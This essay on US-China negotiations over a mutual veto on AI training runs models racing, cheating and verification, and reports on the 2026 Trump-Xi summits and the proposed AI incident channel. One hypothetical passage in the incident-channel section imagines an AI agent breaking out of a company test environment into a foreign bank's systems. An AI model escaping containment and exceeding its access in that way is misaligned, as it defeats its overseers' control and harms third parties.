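If the two sides could transfer value without loss, the size of the lead would not matter. An agreement gives them 2 in total, and a race gives them *U*(1 − *r*), where *U* is the value of winning and *r* is the risk of catastrophe. Whenever *U*(1 − *r*) is below 2, some payment between them would make the agreement better for both. This is always true when winning is worth 1.5, but when winning is worth 4, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 50%.

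A large payment could make the agreement less stable, though, because the laggard would have less to lose by cheating. If it paid 0.08, it would keep the agreement as long as its chance of winning after cheating first was below 68%. If it paid 0.5, that threshold would fall to 37%. The leader would also want the payment to last as long as the limits. China could promise trade concessions and then withdraw them, but the United States could not easily recover the months of AI progress it had given up.

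In 1922 the negotiators gave the United States a higher cap on warships than Japan, the weaker of the two Pacific rivals, and compensated Japan with limits on foreign bases. An AI agreement could similarly let American companies keep more chips than Chinese ones, but Beijing might one day resent that ratio as much as Japanese admirals resented theirs.

### Where the assumptions fail

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably not as bad as a catastrophe, since most governments would rather submit to other people than see AI destroy everyone. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 and the other values stay the same, the leader's expected value from racing rises from 1.08 to 1.13, and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.49. The leader would then join an agreement only if it believed the risk was at least about 21%. Both countries would also have more reason to break an existing agreement.

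The model also assumes that both countries estimate the risk equally. If American officials put it at 5% and Chinese officials at 30%, the United States would expect a payoff of 1.14 from racing and would stay out of a mutual limit, however worried China was. A leading country that feared catastrophe might hide its concern, because a lagging country would offer more to persuade a rival that seemed unafraid.

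A large lead may itself reduce the risk, because a country far ahead could use some of that lead to work on safety and still finish first. If this lowered the risk from 20% to 10%, the expected payoff from racing for a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rise from 0.96, where it joins the limit, to 1.08, where it stays out. American officials who wanted to race could therefore accept that AI was dangerous and still argue that a bigger lead was the best protection.

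Without an agreement, fear of catastrophe may not restrain countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race it models, waiting does not make catastrophe any less likely, because the rival can go ahead alone. The expected harm from a disaster therefore has no effect on a country's decision to deploy its AI. An enforceable agreement could change this, because a country that held back would ensure that its rival did too.

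Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the leader may be more willing than the laggard to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries pause, they still compete but develop superintelligence safely, so a leader with an 80% chance of winning keeps that chance. When the winner takes everything and the leader's advantage is fairly certain to matter, the leader joins a pause under their formula even if a catastrophe would be only 4% as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard joins only if a catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as victory would be good.

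The two models give different results because the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model ends the contest and preserves the present balance, while a pause in the other model leaves the leader's advantage in place. A mutual veto could have either effect. A veto over only new training would at first preserve the American lead, but the United States would have less reason to join if China used its veto to obtain American technology.

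In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a leader could safely pause. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it catches up, so it would need twelve months to reach a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years, a follower that secretly resumed its research could catch up in less than six months.

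As this time shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to catch a secret project early enough to respond. Gan finds that the agreement can last while monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, that is about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. The figures are illustrative, and many come from the AI Futures Project's own scenario, but the mechanism supports Davidson's proposal to stop building data centers during a deal.

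### Locks or inspections

The model also explains why Aarne and Petrie expect a hardware veto to be less stable than verification alone. A country that secretly broke the locks on its own chips would get a longer head start, because its rival's chips would still be locked.

Suppose the first side to cheat has a 60% chance of winning under verification alone, and a 90% chance if it has broken the locks and its rival has not. With *U* at 1.5 and the risk at 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.22 in the second, so it is better than keeping the agreement only in the second. The 60% and 90% are invented, but they illustrate how stronger enforcement could increase the reward for escaping it.

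The cheater first has to break the locks. If its rival discovered the attempt and an even race followed, the cheater would get 0.675. Trying would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 60%. But a search for flaws in a chip might take place in an ordinary laboratory, and nobody would notice if it failed. The agreement would then still hold, so the country would have reason to try even if success was unlikely. Inspections of the chips would not reveal such a search, though spies or whistleblowers might.

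The main disadvantage of verification alone is that a collapse of the agreement could set off a sudden race. The model partly hides this, because in it the danger of a race gives each country another reason not to cheat and so makes the agreement more stable. If one of them cheated anyway, that danger would remain.

A small violation need not end an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. This is more practical when its rival has not fallen far behind, for example because inspectors found a single undeclared data center early.

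If growing computing power cut the time a rival had to respond to cheating from a year to a few weeks, the cheater might win before the rival could restart its own research, even with every chip unlocked. Chip locks that took months to break would then be more useful, and two governments that began with inspections might want to add locks later.

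## What Washington and Beijing agreed and refused in 2026

The country leading in AI would give up the most under a mutual limit, and in 2026 President Trump repeatedly spoke against restricting AI. He and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to an American account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits training runs or gives either country a veto over the other's.

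### Beijing in May

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Yet the two presidents had discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House may have left this out because it had nothing definite to announce.

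Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more enthusiastic, crediting the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The promise of the new consultation channels seemed uncertain in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford.

The talks would be the first on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office. The Biden administration held one such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024.

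### Washington in September

The talks began shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said officials held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, focused on creating the incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

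Washington and Beijing therefore took up AI in the same talks as tariffs and rare earths. If the two countries ever held keys to each other's training runs, this link would make it easier for either one to withhold its key to extract concessions on other issues.

On September 24, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said in his opening remarks that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In saying this, Xi did not confirm Trump's description of the Chinese position, but he didn't ask for any particular limit either.

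Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries would set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American version is nearly identical, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both, shows two differences. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in" November.

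The American name for the dialogue uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the sense used in Plan A. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

### What the incident channel could do

If an AI agent broke out of an American company's test environment and into a Chinese bank's computers, Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States. With a quick message, Washington could explain that the breakout was an accident and help the bank stop the agent.

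Neither government has published rules for such messages. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each country would have to tell the other. Washington could also share only what American companies had told it, and a company might wait weeks to admit that it had lost control of an agent.

The White House described the AI channel in one sentence, with less detail than the plan for a joint missile warning center in Moscow, which specified what to report about each launch.

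Even a working channel would not replace a veto, because it would be used to report problems that had already happened. But a keyholder that refused to sign could use the channel to explain why, without the days or weeks that General Milley needed to arrange a call. In September the two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

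### Shenzhen in November

In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted the talks to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

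A keyholder would need some way to judge an unfinished model, and shared tests would help. But Bessent was talking about tests before release, when the company has already trained the model and can use it internally. Even if a country ran every recommended test, the tests wouldn't limit which models it could train.

Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Their personal relationship is a weak basis for an arrangement like Plan A, which has to survive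 at least one change of president.

Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). While there, he also told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and he said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. His language had softened since September, when he expected no guardrails at all, but companies still had no rule to follow.

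The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's main achievements.

His own descriptions of the agreement differ. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of a single target. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would still allow a drone to make that choice alone. The word "involved" is also loose, since it covers an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute and can hardly have considered each one.

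In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer, and the article does not mention a military agreement. The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional forces, if Beijing sees it the same way.

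A promise about military decisions restricts how armed forces use a model, so a company could train any model it wanted without breaking the promise. It would also be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector would have to know how a rival's commanders give orders.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session. No news report of one had appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the two presidents may have counted their own conversation as the session. If the session was postponed, the dialogue missed the only date both governments had published for it.

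### Why Washington resists binding limits

Trump's main reason is the American lead. In September he played down the need to slow development, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the White House summit later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

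This reasoning is strongest against threats from China. A better American model may well help stop a Chinese cyberattack, but it does little to reduce the danger that an American company loses control of its own model, unless the company uses its lead for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September but still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He evidently thought the United States had limited room to slow down.

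American officials have said less in public about whether China would keep an agreement on AI. Bessent told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, but this was a general warning, not an accusation of cheating. The rare-earth trade gives a more concrete reason for doubt. In May, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about shortages, but in September it was still working with China to bring shipments back to appropriate levels. If Washington cannot get a promise about rare earths carried out within four months, it will be slow to accept one about secret computing projects.

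The third reason is that Washington rejects international control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. The administration did not oppose all verification. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. But he was offering to check other countries' laboratories, while a mutual veto would let China check American data centers.

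Kratsios's argument applies less directly to a mutual veto than to a UN agency, because Washington would hold a veto itself and no majority could outvote it. But anyone who objects to foreign officials directing American AI would probably object even more if the officials were Chinese.

### A Chinese signature under American law

Trump could agree to a dialogue with Beijing without asking Congress, because talks place no duty on American companies. He would have to ask Congress before requiring a company to wait for China's approval.

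A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator took part. Congress would probably also have to pass a law requiring locked chips and forbidding companies to remove the locks. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international obligation does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce, and that the president cannot make it so by himself.

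A second problem is that China would make each decision after Congress had voted. A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in 2006, in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The United States had joined a treaty whose member countries met regularly to decide how much of the chemical each could still use. An environmental group sued the American government, arguing that it had allowed more than those decisions permitted. The court ruled that the later decisions were political commitments, not enforceable law. It warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing legislative power to an international body.

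A refusal from Beijing would be a later decision of that kind, made by one foreign government rather than a group that included the United States. Congress might reduce the problem by making it illegal, in the statute itself, to operate a chip without two valid signatures. No court has ruled on such a law. Companies could also demand compensation for idle chips, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts often reject such claims when a rule only makes property less profitable, but few rules have left so much expensive equipment dependent on a rival government.

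Congress is sometimes willing to open private companies to international inspectors, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it may want safeguards in return. The 1998 law that put the convention into effect requires inspectors to have the owner's consent or a warrant, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception in a law on AI would let the president override Beijing's refusal whenever he thought a training run important enough, so the veto would restrain only companies he did not support.

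China has already stopped an American company's plans without relying on American law. In 2018 the chip company Qualcomm needed approval from Chinese competition regulators to buy NXP, a Dutch firm, for $44 billion. The other required regulators had approved the purchase, but China, then in a tariff dispute with the United States, had not answered by the deadline. Qualcomm gave up and paid NXP $2 billion. China denied any connection with the dispute. That December, after Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the purchase if Qualcomm tried again.

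Qualcomm obeyed because it earned much of its revenue in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so Beijing has no comparable leverage over them. In practice, a veto over their training runs would need both American law and locks inside the chips.

Law is a smaller obstacle in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. Chinese companies need official permission before they give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement, but the government that grants it would also be signing the agreement. This gives Washington little reassurance, because Beijing could easily reverse any legal changes it made to admit inspectors.

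### What China asks for and what it has offered

Xi made the same appeal for human control in September and November. He could keep making it without accepting any restriction on Chinese training, because human control need not mean foreign control. A Chinese model controlled by Chinese officials is under human control, and so is an American model controlled by its company. Still, the appeal sounds closer to a limit than anything Trump has said.

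He also wants AI to spread. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth, urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries, and promised $20 million for regional cooperation in digital technology and other fields.

China prefers to make AI rules through the United Nations. After the September summit, a reporter asked whether a dialogue with Washington alone meant China had moved toward the American approach (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

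A mutual veto would therefore fit poorly with both governments' principles, because it would be more binding than Washington wants and would exclude the many UN members whose support Beijing seeks. China joined AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. Those partners might not welcome an arrangement in which two rich AI powers decided which models the world could have.

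Beijing's strongest complaint is about American export controls, and the timing of the November restrictions, three days before the summit, reinforced it. In China's view, the United States already holds a partial veto over Chinese training because it decides which foreign chips Chinese companies may buy. Bessent said that the H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under license, and that they were ordering few of them while China tried to develop its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

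A formal veto might appeal to Beijing if it replaced this one-sided control with a mutual one. It would be unattractive if the export controls stayed, because Washington could then veto Chinese training runs as well as restrict China's access to chips.

In its statements from the three summits, China did not offer to limit training if the United States did the same, or to admit inspectors to data centers. Its nearest proposal came in 2018, when it told a UN group in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition was so narrow that it left out most of the weapons that worried other countries. China does accept some international inspection, at chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites. But it has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it could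 make the same argument about computing power.

### Silence about a veto

No American or Chinese official mentions a mutual veto in the published results or reported remarks from the three summits. Trump's promise to block anything that would control AI would rule one out if he meant it literally, but that is an inference from a general statement, since nobody had asked him about shared keys.

China's silence on a mutual veto is harder to interpret. Its government says AI must stay under human control and objects to foreign interference in its technology, but neither position establishes whether it would accept a mutual veto. Officials may have said nothing because neither country had proposed one and the chips it would need did not exist.

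It is politically harder for a leader to take up a plan he has publicly rejected than one he has never discussed. Even so, leaders can change a stated position quickly, as Trump did between September and November. But a leader's silence about a plan is not evidence that he is privately interested in it, and both governments spent the year trying to depend less on each other's technology.

### How much the talks could lead to

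Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as essential to global competition. She thinks this makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Other analysts in the same report expected modest steps that might lead to deeper ties as more people used AI.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw more value in the September results. He argued that regular meetings between officials and between the two militaries could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two presidents could. But Russia shut down New START's joint commission over Ukraine, which is a reason for caution about relying on such meetings.

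George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could produce quick results and build trust. This is sensible, but a successful farm deal would be weak evidence of whether either country would let the other stop its most valuable research. If AI improves as quickly as Plan A assumes, there may also be little time to deal with easier subjects first.

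Some Chinese commentators doubt that Washington is acting out of concern for safety. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported their claims that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The American suspicion is the reverse, that China wants limits in order to catch up. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem.

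Kreps and Wang differ mainly over how much to judge the talks by what they produce this year. For a mutual veto, the useful test would be whether the two governments move from exchanging opinions to exchanging facts that one side would prefer to keep secret, such as the size of a planned training run. Neither government had announced such an exchange by early December.

### Britain's proposed compact

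On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use that year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

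The compact would not require anyone's consent before a training run. The independent checks are its most demanding element, because the dialogue between Washington and Beijing has no published equivalent. They could give countries practice in the verification that a veto would also need, if they reached inside data centers. But a rival government would learn almost nothing from them if companies could choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

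Burnham's central principle is almost the same as Xi's, so Beijing could endorse it without conceding much. Washington may be harder to persuade because it objects to global governance, although a compact among governments would not have to create an international body. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits, possibly measured by perplexity. These would avoid Washington's objection because AI companies would agree on them among themselves.

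Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff truce expires on January 10, so trade is likely to take up much of the meeting.
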